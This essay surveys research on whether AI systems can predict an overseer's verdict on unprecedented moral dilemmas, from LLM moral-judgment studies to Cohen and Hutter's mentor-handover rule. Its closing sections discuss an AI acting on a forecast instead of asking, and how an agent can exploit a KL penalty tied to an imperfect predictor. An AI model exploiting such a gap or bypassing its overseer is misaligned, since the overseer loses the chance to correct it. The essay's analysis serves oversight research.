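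Madur did not collect human verdicts, but did find that at least one of the five models differed from the rest on 21 of the 100 scenarios. If each model's verdict were treated as a prediction of Ana's, at least one prediction would be wrong in each of those 21. Letting the models reason before answering changed between 1% and 9% of their verdicts, depending on the model. After reasoning, the models seemed to agree more on the 21 disputed scenarios, but Madur had chosen those scenarios because the models disagreed on them, so some convergence would be expected by chance.

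### Cases that divide people

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested models on real-life dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel, such as one over refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school, and ask whether they were in the wrong. All the posts dated from July to December 2024, after the GPT models' training data ended. The final set had 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 for each.

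The researchers asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it. They compared the share of "acceptable" answers from the model with the share from people. If 60% of people's answers and 90% of the model's were "acceptable", the gap would be 0.30. The average gap was 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. Pooling the answers of all ten models reduced the average gap to 0.22.

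The match was good where at least 90% of commenters agreed and got worse as agreement fell. On the dilemmas that split people almost evenly, the gap was about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the pool. Even the best models often gave the same answer nearly every time on these dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

Part of this pattern follows from how the gap is calculated. A model that always gives the majority's answer will match a unanimous crowd perfectly and be off by 0.40 when people split 60 to 40. Russo and colleagues report that the different levels of agreement were almost equally common in their data. On such data, this model would have an average gap of roughly 0.25, which is what the GPT models scored. The average gap therefore does not measure how often the models chose the side that most people rejected.

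This measure also doesn't show how well a model predicts one person's verdict, which is what an overseer's AI needs to do. If 60% of people would permit deleting the copies and nothing is known about Ana, a model that always answers "permit" has a gap of 0.40 and a 60% chance of being right about her. A model that answers "permit" at random 60% of the time has no gap, but only a 52% chance of being right about her (0.6² + 0.4²). Reproducing the spread of opinion is useful for showing users that people disagree, but always giving the majority answer is a better way to predict the verdict of someone unknown.

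Another reason to expect a gap is that people judged the original posts, while the models judged retellings. Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retell each dilemma in neutral language to stop models from recognising the forum, and kept only those that it never identified as forum posts. A later study of the same forum showed that retelling a dilemma can change a model's verdict even if the quarrel stays the same.

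Other work suggests that the trouble extends beyond this forum and this measure. In *Morality is Contextual* (2025), models were asked to choose among three possible evaluations of an act, and they generally matched people about 44 to 46% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. These figures probably understate how well the best current systems would do, because some of the models were small and one of those often failed to give any of the three answers.

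### Changing the point of view or the format

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) had four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decide who was at fault in 2,939 posts from early 2025. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. Another model then rewrote the posts in eleven ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict.

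Van Nuenen and Sachdeva first ran the same posts repeatedly and found that between 4% and 13% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than the variation between identical runs. Changing the point of view altered 24.3%. Retelling the story in the third person altered 27.3%, while keeping the first person but removing the forum's jargon altered 21.3%.

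In one post, a man's girlfriend asked for a cup of Earl Grey. He hesitated because caffeine makes her anxious, and she felt judged. Three of the four models returned a verdict that no one was at fault. The man had ended his post by asking whether he was in the wrong. When the researchers replaced that question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four models returned a verdict that he was at fault.

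Verdicts also depended on how the models were asked to answer. Asking for the explanation before the verdict, rather than after it, changed 22.8% of verdicts. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of the posts, but 39% of its verdicts changed when the researchers moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions. When the models saw only the post and answered freely, the share of responses that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%.

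The format figures depend partly on how free answers are sorted into verdicts. Two people who sorted them by hand agreed on only 66%, although they agreed on 89% when they only had to decide whether the narrator was to blame. The format tests also used equal numbers of posts from each of the four fault categories, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. The format tests therefore contained more fragile cases than the rewriting tests, which makes van Nuenen and Sachdeva's claim that format matters most less secure than their finding that it matters.

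Extended reasoning did not solve the problem. Four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts across formats.

People's verdicts also depend on wording, order and response format, so a model whose verdicts never changed would predict them poorly. Its verdicts need to change when the overseer's would, and by about as much. Ana might well think worse of a man who insists he did nothing wrong, in which case the three models whose verdicts shifted against him predicted hers correctly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not show the rewritten posts to people, so their results cannot show whether the models are sensitive to the same changes as people are. Schröder and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Garcia and colleagues in which models' moral judgments shifted more than people's when the framing changed.

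Morally irrelevant context can affect a language model's verdicts much more than it affects people's. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short pleasant, neutral or unpleasant stories before moral questions. Unpleasant stories, which might describe a foul smell, raised the probability that Qwen3-4B, a small model, would answer "It's wrong" about everyday acts by more than 20 percentage points. Shaw and colleagues compare this with human psychology, but the disgust experiments found almost no effect on people's verdicts.

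The largest effect was in another small model, Llama-3.2-3B. In cases with a clear answer, it was over 30 points less likely to follow a moral rule after an unpleasant story than after no story. Compared with a neutral story, the largest fall in any model was smaller, at over 10 points, so much of the effect came from adding any text at all. GPT-4.1, which is much larger, showed no reliable shift on two of the three sets of questions.

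Training can remove some of this instability. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind rewarded a small model for arguing well about dilemmas from classic novels. Swapping the order of the two options reversed the model's verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous cases before training and 6.6% afterwards. But the model sided with the narrator about as often as before (44.0% of the time, down from 45.3%), and it became slightly worse at choosing the moral of a fable (53.4% correct, down from 56.5%). High consistency can also be a mistake, as it was for GPT-4o-mini in the case of the elder's beard.

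### The same verdict for different reasons

If a model reaches the same verdicts as people by weighing different considerations, it will fail on cases where those considerations favor different verdicts. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) provides some evidence of such a difference in weighing. Five models and two groups of people (125 and 742) evaluated a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the doctor's moral character across these choices in the same order as people did, but portrayed the whistleblowing doctor as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile. In four of the five models, competitive motives were also less closely related to judgments of character than they were in people.

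The rankings alone show no difference between models and people. But if a doctor in a new case reported a rival to get the rival's job, people who pay attention to competitive motives might lower their opinion of the doctor more than the models would. Wu and Dreher did not test such a case, but their result gives a reason to test one.

Russo and colleagues found a related difference in the reasons models and people gave for their verdicts on the forum dilemmas. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The models therefore explained their verdicts with a narrower range of values, but they may not have relied on a narrower range to reach them, because stated reasons are uncertain evidence of what produced a verdict, in models as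 in people.

Russo and colleagues used the difference to improve the match by giving the models sets of values drawn from the reasons people had offered in dilemmas on the same topic. They report that this improved alignment by 64.3%. The method requires human reasons about the topic, and while there are thousands for quarrels about money or weddings, there may be none for the deletion of copied minds. Values taken from a related topic, such as pets or software, would carry that topic's assumptions.

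### Predicting one person

An overseer's AI can use what it knows about her, but her age and gender may not be enough. When Russo and colleagues told models to answer as a forum member of a particular age and gender, the models matched human opinion slightly less well than the plain GPT models did. The study measured agreement with a crowd, though, so such details might still help predict an individual's verdicts.

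A person's earlier verdicts are a more promising basis for prediction. The kidney-allocation models learned about each person from that person's own choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) proposes a test of whether a language model can do the same without further training. Each of 132 people had made 40 choices between patients. The model is given 20 of one person's choices and must predict the other 20 as if it were that person. Two simpler programs learn from the same 20 choices, to show whether the language model does any better.

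The design rightly scores predictions about individuals, but all 40 choices involve the same kind of decision, with only the patients' details changing. After 20 of them, the model has already seen the person trade off the features that will decide the next 20. It would learn much less about the weight an overseer would give to a copied mind from her earlier verdicts on privacy, animals and workplace safety. For unprecedented dilemmas, the important question is how much a person's verdicts in one domain help predict their verdicts in an unrelated one, and experiments with language models have barely tested this.

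### What a proper test would need

The cases would have to be written after the model's training ended and kept private until it had made its predictions. Recent cases can still pose familiar problems. The forum posts were newer than the GPT models' training data, but quarrels between relatives are among the most familiar moral problems. Case writers should aim for cases that raise a new consideration, as with the copies, and ask participants afterwards whether they had met anything like it before.

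Each participant would first judge a range of familiar cases, which the model would see, and then judge the new ones alone. The researchers would keep each person's answers separate and ask the model for its own verdict, a forecast of most people's verdict, and a forecast of that participant's verdict. If the individual forecasts match participants' verdicts no more often than the model's own verdicts do, the earlier answers have not improved its predictions. Other useful comparisons are the majority verdict of the other participants, predictions from a simple statistical model of the person's past answers, and guesses by a colleague who knows the person well.

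Such a test would need many cases. If a model correctly predicts about 70% of Ana's verdicts on 100 new cases, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so even a six-point advantage over guessing the majority verdict could easily be luck. Writing more than 100 new cases would be hard, and by the fiftieth dilemma about artificial minds, Ana would no longer be new to the subject. Recruiting many participants and giving each a few cases is more practical, but it would only show how well the model predicts individuals in general, not how well it predicts Ana.

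The researchers would also have to vary the wording and order of the new cases across participants, and they should tell the model which version each person saw. They should also get each prediction under several prompts, to test whether the model's predictions depend on the format as much as the verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study did.

Finally, participants would judge some of the new cases again after a few weeks. Only their first answers should count toward the score, because the cases would no longer be new to them the second time. The repeat answers would help estimate roughly how often people contradict themselves, and therefore how many of the model's errors no predictor could have avoided.

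## What could a prediction of an unformed verdict be right about?

In a test like the one just described, researchers can check a prediction simply by asking the participant and comparing the two answers. An AI that acts on a prediction may never ask. If it deletes the 1,000 copies because "Ana would approve", it isn't obvious what makes that claim true or false.

The sentence could be about at least four things: the answer Ana would give if asked in one exactly specified way; the spread of answers she might give if asked in many reasonable ways; the verdict that best fits her other judgments; or her reflective verdict, the one she would reach after more information, argument and thought. An AI can be right about one of these and wrong about the rest.

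### One answer to one question

Suppose the AI predicts that Ana will press "yes" if it sends her a particular message with "yes" and "no" buttons at eight this evening. The prediction is true if she gets the message and presses "yes", and the AI can check it by sending the message.

The specification has to cover everything about how Ana is asked that might change her verdict. Otherwise, the same prediction could be right under one version of the question and wrong under another. But this exactness limits what a correct prediction shows. If Ana would have pressed "no" had the message opened with the copies' plea, a correct prediction shows how she reacts to a particular message and little about any wider opinion of copied minds.

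### How accurate could the best predictor be?

If Ana's answer varies from one occasion to the next, even the best predictor will sometimes be wrong. The prediction ceiling is the highest accuracy any predictor could reach, given how much the person's answer varies.

Suppose Ana says yes with probability p each time she faces the same question. Two of her answers differ if she says yes and then no, or no and then yes. Each of these has probability p(1 − p), so

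chance that two answers differ = 2p(1 − p)

A predictor who knows p, but not what Ana will say tonight, does best by always guessing her more likely answer:

best accuracy = max(p, 1 − p)

If p is 0.8, for example, her answers differ 32% of the time and the best predictor is right 80% of the time.

Researchers can observe reversals but not p, the probability that a person gives their usual answer. In sacrificial dilemmas, 14% of verdicts reversed within a week. If everyone wavered equally, people give their usual answer about 92% of the time, which is also the highest accuracy a predictor could reach. If instead 28% of verdicts were coin tosses and the rest were fixed, the best predictor would be right about all the fixed verdicts and half of the coin tosses, or 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 86%.

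No other mixture of steady and unsteady verdicts gives a ceiling outside this range. The ceiling is at least 86% because the best predictor cannot miss more often than people reverse themselves. If m is the probability of a person's more likely answer, the predictor misses with probability 1 − m, and their two answers differ with probability 2m(1 − m), which is at least as large because m is at least a half. The upper limit holds because accuracy falls faster and faster as a verdict's reversal rate rises, so concentrating the same number of reversals in a few very unsteady verdicts lowers accuracy more than spreading them evenly.

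A predictor that repeats each person's answer from last week is right 86% of the time in both cases. No predictor can do better if the reversals come from people answering some dilemmas at random, with even odds. But if every verdict has a small chance of departing from the person's usual answer, a predictor that knows those usual answers could gain six percentage points. So we can't tell from the reversal rate alone whether a model with 86% accuracy could improve.

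Ratings have a similar limit. Suppose each rating is the person's usual rating plus a passing deviation. If the deviations on two occasions are unrelated to each other and to the usual ratings, and equally large on average, the test-retest correlation equals the share of the variance that comes from usual ratings. In the sacrificial dilemmas that correlation was 0.66. The best available prediction is the person's usual rating, and its correlation with a single rating is the square root of that share:

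√0.66 ≈ 0.81

An early ChatGPT model reached a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings. That doesn't break this limit, because most of the temporary deviations cancel out in an average.

All these calculations need assumptions that may fail for Ana:

- Her second answer must not depend on her first. If people remember what they said and repeat it, reversals become rarer and the calculated ceiling is too high for a fresh answer.
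- Her value of p must stay the same. If the reversals were lasting changes of mind, a predictor who knew what had changed her mind could be right every time.
- The predictor must know nothing special about the occasion. One who knew that Ana had spent the afternoon reading about hostages might do better than the ceiling.

The 14% also leaves out the answers that moved to the midpoint of the scale, "neither" (6%), or away from it (5%). If "neither" counts as a third verdict, 25% of verdicts changed, and by the same reasoning the ceiling is between 75% and about 86%. The higher figure again assumes that everyone wavers equally, and also that each person's two less common answers are equally likely.

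Nobody has measured the ceiling for a first answer to an unprecedented dilemma. It could be lower than any of these figures if Ana's answer depends on which comparison comes to mind, or higher if nearly everyone thinks of the same one.

### The spread of answers

An AI could predict how Ana's answers would vary instead of predicting a single yes or no. Suppose two descriptions of the 1,000 copies contain the same facts, but one opens with the patients who need the vaccine and the other with the copies' request not to be deleted. To use invented numbers, the AI might predict an 80% chance that Ana approves the deletion under the first description and 35% under the second.

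The average is 57.5%, which makes Ana look nearly undecided. She would have the same average if the description made no difference to her, but then knowing which description she was given would not help a predictor.

| | Patients first | Plea first | Average | Best accuracy, wording known | Best accuracy, wording unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The description matters to Ana | 80% | 35% | 57.5% | 72.5% | 57.5% |
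| The description does not matter | 57.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% |

In the first row, a predictor that knows the description should guess "yes" when the patients come first (right 80% of the time) and "no" when the plea comes first (right 65% of the time). The average leaves out the information needed to make these guesses.

The average also depends on which descriptions are included. If a designer lists four reasonable descriptions and three of them open with the plea, the average falls to (0.80 + 3 × 0.35) / 4, or about 46%. The AI would now predict that Ana is more likely to refuse than approve, although nothing about her has changed. A prediction about the spread is therefore true or false only once somebody has chosen the elicitations and their weights. It would be defensible to weight them by how often people at the company would put the question that way, but a company that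 wants the deletion might favour the wording that gets approval.

The 80% is also ambiguous. It could mean that Ana would approve on 80% of the evenings when she might read the patients-first description, or that 80% of people with a record like hers would always approve and the rest never would. In the second case, Ana's answer may be steady, and the AI just doesn't know which group she belongs to. Learning more about her would then help, but it wouldn't raise the prediction ceiling, which comes from variability in her own answers.

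A single answer can't refute an 80% forecast. Researchers can check many such forecasts together, across people and cases, with the descriptions assigned at random. Of all the answers that the AI gave an 80% chance of approval, about 80% should turn out to be approvals. An AI with this property is well calibrated. But calibration is easy to achieve by giving everyone the overall approval rate, so researchers also need a measure that rewards sharper forecasts. A common one is the Brier score,

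(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and a lower score is better. If Ana's true probabilities are 80% and 35%, separate forecasts for the two descriptions would score about 0.194 on average, while a forecast of 57.5% for both would score about 0.244.

Such a test would show whether the AI's forecasts can be trusted in general. It wouldn't reveal Ana's own spread of possible verdicts on the copies, because she can read only one description first.

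### Is there an answer she would have given?

Suppose the AI deletes the copies and nobody ever asks Ana. Intuitively, if somebody had asked her for a yes or a no, either she would have said yes or she would have said no, and the AI's prediction was right or wrong accordingly. This intuition relies on a general principle called conditional excluded middle: either C would have happened if A had, or C would not have happened if A had.

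The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis disagreed about this principle, although both explained "would" using possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have gone. On both accounts, what Ana would have said depends on what she says in the closest worlds, those most similar to ours, in which somebody asks her. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* traces their disagreement to whether two worlds can tie for closest. Stalnaker assumed they cannot, so Ana gives one answer in the single closest world. Lewis allowed ties. Ana might think of hostages and say no in one world, and think of old files and say yes in another that is equally close. For Lewis, it is then false that she would have said yes and also false that she would have said no.

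Lewis's example was the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. It doesn't seem true that if they had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian, or that Verdi would have been French. Stalnaker replied that "most similar" is vague. One way of making it precise makes Bizet Italian and another makes Verdi French, but every way makes one of the two claims true. So it is true that one or the other would have been the case, even though it is indeterminate which.

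So even Stalnaker's account doesn't guarantee a definite yes or no answer to every question nobody asked. If the hostages world and the old-files world are equally good candidates for the closest world, he would say that Ana's answer is indeterminate, and Lewis would reject both the claim that she would have said yes and the claim that she would have said no. *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?* doubts that such claims have objective truth values at all, and notes that both philosophers accept that the claims depend on context and are often indeterminate.

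Probability gives Stalnaker's side its strongest support. Most people think there is a 50% chance that a fair coin nobody flipped would have landed heads, and a 50% chance that it would have landed tails. These add up to 100%, which leaves no chance that both claims are false. Mandelkern (2018), in *Talking about Worlds*, also uses such judgments to defend the principle. A forecaster who says there was an 80% chance that Ana would have approved seems to be making the same kind of judgment. Someone on Lewis's side could answer that the 80% is the chance that Ana approves given that somebody asks her, and that a forecaster can estimate this without believing there is a fact about what she would have said when nobody asked.

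Todd, Rabern and Schwarz object in *Illusions of Commutativity* with the example of 100 identical, truly random coins that are never flipped. If there is a fact about how each would have landed, some would presumably have landed heads and others tails, yet nothing about the coins or the rest of the world accounts for the difference. They also question the evidence from ordinary language. People hear "it's not true that the coin would have landed heads" as "the coin would have landed tails", which suggests that one of the two must be true. But people also hear "I don't think Sam is at home" as "I think Sam is not at home", and it doesn't follow that everyone has an opinion about everything. A typical two-year-old, for example, has no view on whether Homer was a real person. Similarly, "Ana doesn't think the deletion is acceptable" may sound like a verdict against it even if she has never considered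 the matter.

The best reply for determinacy is that ordinary facts about Ana, rather than chance, may settle her answer before she has an opinion. If she would say yes to a message and Ben would say no, the difference could come from their memories, their habits and what each had been doing that day. If such facts settle her answer, much as the pins in a lock settle whether an untried key would open it, then determinacy doesn't require an unexplained fact about an imaginary conversation.

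This reply works well for a single answer, provided that the exact message and moment are fixed and chance events in the brain make no difference. It works less well for the loose claim that Ana would have approved "if somebody had asked", which leaves the message and moment open. If her answer would depend on them, the facts about her brain don't determine which message and moment we mean. If she would give the same answer however and whenever somebody asked, Lewis and Stalnaker agree that there is a fact about what she would have said, but nobody has shown that the copies are such a case.

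### The verdict that fits her other judgments

A designer might care more about what Ana's existing views imply than about what she would have said on a particular evening. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* describes a version of this idea, narrow reflective equilibrium, which combines a person's considered moral judgments with a small set of principles that organises them. The principles can apply to matters on which the person had no confident view, as a grammar applies to new sentences.

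On this reading, the prediction is true if approval follows from the principles that best fit Ana's other judgments, whatever she would say if asked. A designer could check the principles without mentioning the copies by setting aside some of Ana's past verdicts, working out principles from the rest, and seeing whether those principles lead to the verdicts set aside.

The check can succeed and still leave the copies undecided. Suppose Ana has always protected beings that have experiences, and every such being she has judged also had an animal's body. In the weighing model from the kidney studies, let w₁ be the weight she gives to having experiences and w₂ the weight she gives to having an animal's body. Her past verdicts reveal only the sum of the two. If the sum is 6, all of these possibilities fit her record equally well:

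| Weight on experiences (w₁) | Weight on an animal's body (w₂) | Weight against killing an animal | Weight against deleting a copy that has experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The AI would need Ana's verdict on something that has only one of the two features, such as a film robot she believes can suffer. Without one, there may be no single verdict that best fits her judgments. A thousand more verdicts about people and animals wouldn't help, because the two features would still occur together. Preferring the simplest principle wouldn't help either, since the first and last rows are equally simple.

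Principles that fit Ana's verdicts well also preserve her mistakes. If she has always approved of something because she was misinformed about it, the principles will extend that approval to new cases. She might reject the principles as soon as she saw them written down.

### The verdict after reflection

The philosopher John Rawls wanted a method that could correct such mistakes. In his wide reflective equilibrium, a person considers many possible principles and the arguments for and against them, then revises principles and judgments until they agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls started from judgments that people make when they are reasonably well informed, calm and without a stake in the answer. He also let them discard judgments they made with hesitation. Under that rule, Ana might discard her first reaction to the copies. The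 philosopher Joseph Raz objected that a lack of confidence is no reason to discard a judgment before reflection begins.

Wide equilibrium also allows for cases that are new to the person. The encyclopedia's example is the ethics of generative AI, about which someone may have no earlier judgments. A principle may still apply to such cases, and the person can then form new judgments that agree or disagree with it. So at some point Ana has to judge whether what a principle implies about the copies is acceptable, and the method doesn't simply calculate her verdict from her starting views.

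Ideal-observer theories use a different kind of idealisation. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall, 2006) explains that, on these theories, an act is right because an ideal observer would approve of it. The best-known version comes from a 1952 article by the philosopher Roderick Firth. According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts, perceives and imagines without limit, has no personal interests or passions at stake, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person.

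If all of Firth's ideal observers would react in the same way, their verdict doesn't depend on Ana's own values, and an AI that predicted it would be predicting what is right rather than what she thinks. To define a reflective verdict that is Ana's own, a designer has to idealise Ana herself, for example by imagining her with full information and unlimited time.

Kawall argues that people can predict an ideal observer without being able to think like one, just as we can predict how a bat will react to something without having echolocation. He thinks we only need to be reliably right, and that people of good character who know the relevant facts will be, at least in a broad range of cases. He accepts that our judgments will go wrong in some complex cases where we lack crucial information. The comparison with bats is less reassuring for the copies, because we can't correct our predictions of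 an ideal observer by watching one, as we can with bats.

We can check a prediction about a particular course of reflection. The AI might predict that after three months of reading, with two advisers arguing opposite sides, Ana will oppose the deletion. Someone could arrange this and ask her at the end. Even a correct prediction would show only where that course led, because more argument could change her mind. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every principle and argument.

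Whether this kind of evidence is relevant depends on what equilibrium is. *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* contrasts Rawls's partly psychological account with his follower Norman Daniels's deliberately non-psychological one. A prediction about equilibrium is a forecast if equilibrium is a state of mind that Ana might reach. But if equilibrium is a standard for which views are justified, the AI is making a moral argument, which Ana's behaviour alone can't refute.

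### Could reflection end in several places?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that idealisation gives a single answer. *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of them would value. People's values conflict, so idealisation has to do more than give them the knowledge to pursue one clear goal. It has to resolve the conflicts, and different processes of idealisation may resolve them differently.

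Carlsmith suggests that the order alone in which someone reads books or has experiences could leave them with very different values, even if they eventually take in everything. Ana might spend her first month with patients waiting for the vaccine and her second talking with the copies, or the other way round. She would know the same facts either way, but she might come to see the copies as tools in one case and as fellow sufferers in the other. If the two versions of her still disagreed about what to care about, full information wouldn't show which of them had gone wrong.

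Ana can't easily choose the right process either. Her present preferences may conflict about how to reflect as much as they do about the copies. If she relies on them anyway, she can't discover that she chose badly. Asking which process an idealised Ana would choose is circular, because we would first have to know how to idealise her. A process can also too easily produce a person who approves of it. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists, who would then say that the book had enlightened them.

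One reply is that the processes may converge, so it may not matter much where Ana begins. Carlsmith allows for this, and also for partial agreement, which may be more useful. He expects that even if his idealised selves disagreed about a great deal, hardly any would want to spend their resources on eating bricks. Similarly, every reasonable course of reflection might lead Ana to oppose deleting the copies for fun, even if they led her to different verdicts on deleting them for a vaccine. There would then be a clear verdict for the AI to predict in the first case but not in the second.

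Researchers could look for agreement by having similar people go through different courses of reflection and comparing their verdicts. If 19 courses out of 20 led most people to spare the copies, that would be good support for predicting that Ana's reflective verdict would be to spare them. If the courses split 11 to 9, an AI that reported a single reflective verdict would leave out the split, just as the 57.5% average left out the difference between two wordings. The courses would all be short compared with the idealised ones, so agreement among them would be evidence about the endpoint but not proof.

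Carlsmith has another doubt that convergence wouldn't remove. He mentions a friend who was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the *Harry Potter* villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self's authority, because what he would value under certain conditions is one more fact for him to respond to. On this view, people partly create their values by choosing. An AI could correctly predict that a year of reflection would lead Ana to approve the deletion, and Ana could believe the prediction and still decide that the copies should live.

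## When can a predicted verdict stand in for asking?

Ana can reject a prediction of her verdict, even a correct one, but only if someone tells her about it before the AI acts. An AI that acts on its prediction without asking saves her the trouble of answering but takes away her chance to reject it. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how much a question would burden her and how much harm a mistake would do.

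### Comparing the cost of a question with the cost of a mistake

Suppose asking Ana costs c, acting on the wrong verdict costs L, and the AI's forecast is right with probability a. If her answer is always the right verdict, the AI does better on average by acting on its forecast whenever

(1 − a) × L < c

Repeating last week's answers to the sacrificial dilemmas is 86% accurate. At that accuracy, predicting and asking are equally good when a mistake is about 7.1 times as bad as having to ask (1 / 0.14). If a question takes ten minutes of Ana's time, the AI should ask whenever a mistake would be worse than wasting 71 minutes. At 99% accuracy, the break-even point rises to a mistake 100 times as bad as asking, and a mistake about 1,000 copied minds would presumably be worse than that too.

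The value of a has to be the AI's accuracy on cases like the one at hand. An AI could predict 86% of Ana's verdicts correctly overall but get nearly all the familiar cases right and only half of the new ones. The break-even for a new case would then be two instead of seven.

The two mistakes may also differ in severity. Suppose the AI gives an 86% chance that Ana would approve the deletion, that deleting the copies against her wishes would do 100 units of harm, and that sparing them against her wishes would do 10. The expected harm is 14 units for deleting and 8.6 for sparing. If the AI can't reach her, it should spare the copies even though it expects her to approve of deletion. If it can reach her, it should ask as long as asking would do less than 8.6 units of harm.

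The formula treats Ana's answer as correct by definition, but she might answer differently another time. Suppose the aim is to follow her usual verdict, and she gives it 92.4% of the time, as people would in the sacrificial dilemmas if everyone wavered equally. If the forecast matches her usual verdict 86% of the time, asking improves accuracy by only 6.4 percentage points, and the break-even rises to the point where a wrong verdict is about 16 times as bad as having to ask a question. A forecast that always matched her usual verdict would be more accurate than asking her once. Asking on three separate days and following the majority would be right about 98% of the time, but only if she judged the case afresh each day. None of this helps with an unprecedented dilemma, where she has no usual verdict for the forecast to match.

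Asking has other benefits that the formula leaves out. If the company has made Ana responsible for such decisions, asking her produces an actual decision rather than evidence of what she would decide. She may also propose a third option, such as storing the copies for the week, which a yes-or-no forecast would miss.

Ana's answer can also serve as a precedent. If the same question will come up 20 times, and a forecast that is wrong once will be wrong every time, the break-even falls from 7.1 to about 0.36 times the burden of asking. The precedent may still be an accident, since she might have answered differently on an evening when she wasn't thinking about hostages, but she would know what she had decided and could change it.

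### Cohen and Hutter's rule for handing over

An AI needs some way to recognise the cases in which its forecast is unreliable. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give a rule that does not require it to estimate its own accuracy. Their agent tries to obtain reward, a number between 0 and 1 at each step. It has many world-models, which are hypotheses about what its actions would lead to, and assigns each one a probability. It also has mentor-models, which are hypotheses about how the mentor chooses. At each step, the agent does the following:

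1. It takes the most probable world-models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed share β.
2. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of those models. It prefers the plan for which this worst case is best, and calls that value Y.
3. It picks one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the reward X that this mentor would get in this world.
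4. It draws a random positive number Z. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own plan.

To apply this to the copies, suppose the agent has three world-models, with invented numbers:

| World-model | Probability | Reward for deleting | Reward for sparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copies are only files | 70% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Deletion does slight harm | 20% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
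| Deletion is a disaster | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |

If β is 0.85, the agent takes only the first two models and plans to delete the copies, because deleting has a worst case of 0.8. If β is 0.95, it takes all three. Deleting now has a worst case of 0, so the agent plans to spare the copies, and Y is 0.5. Suppose it then picks the first world-model and a mentor who would delete, so X is 0.9. If Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, there is a 20% chance that it is below 0.4 and the mentor takes over.

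So under this rule the agent doesn't refer every new moral question to the mentor. In this example it will usually spare the copies without asking, although people waiting for the vaccine might object. It also considers Ana's disapproval only if some world-model connects it with lower reward.

Cohen and Hutter prove three main results, assuming the agent's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's real way of choosing. In the long run, the agent's expected reward at least approaches what the mentor would get. The probability that the agent hands over to the mentor falls towards zero. For any event in a very broad class, designers can set β close enough to 1 to make it as likely as they want that the agent is never the first to cause that event. The event may still happen if the mentor chooses it.

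The proof of the last result uses a hypothesis that matches the true world until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever after. Until then, the hypothesis and the truth make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour either. If β is high enough, the agent always considers this hypothesis, so the worst case for causing the event is zero reward. The agent then does something else, or hands over if every plan has a worst case of zero. Designers don't need to describe or even think of the disaster beforehand.

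β may have to be very close to 1. The chance of a failure is at most (1 − β) / w, where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the disastrous version. If w is 0.001, β has to be at least 0.9999 for this bound to guarantee a chance of at most 10%. The results apply to an idealised agent that nobody could run in a complex world, and they don't limit how long the agent might keep handing over.

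Cohen and Hutter also use "unprecedented" differently. They apply it to events that have not happened in the agent's history, whereas an unprecedented dilemma is one that is new to the overseer. Once the mentor has deleted one copy, deleting copies is no longer unprecedented in their sense, even if the next copy is the first to ask not to be deleted.

### A forecast in the mentor's place

All three results require the mentor to actually act. The agent updates its mentor-models only on steps where the mentor has chosen the action. If it consulted its own forecast of Ana instead, it would learn nothing new about her. The safety result would also no longer apply, because it permits a first-time event only when the mentor chooses it, and here the agent would be choosing.

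Even Ana's approval would be a weaker safeguard than having her act herself. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor might fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even though we could trust the same mentor not to cause that disaster by accident. Ana might approve a long plan that she would never have carried out herself.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what can go wrong when a prediction replaces a trusted human. Developers of language models commonly reward a model for good answers and penalise it for moving too far from a base model that only predicts text. Suppose Ana would never take a certain action, but a predictor with limited data gives it a 1% chance. An agent that takes the action 1% of the time incurs no penalty, because it is compared with the predictor, not with Ana. If it takes the action every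 time the situation arises, the penalty each time is ln(1 / 0.01), or about 4.6, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

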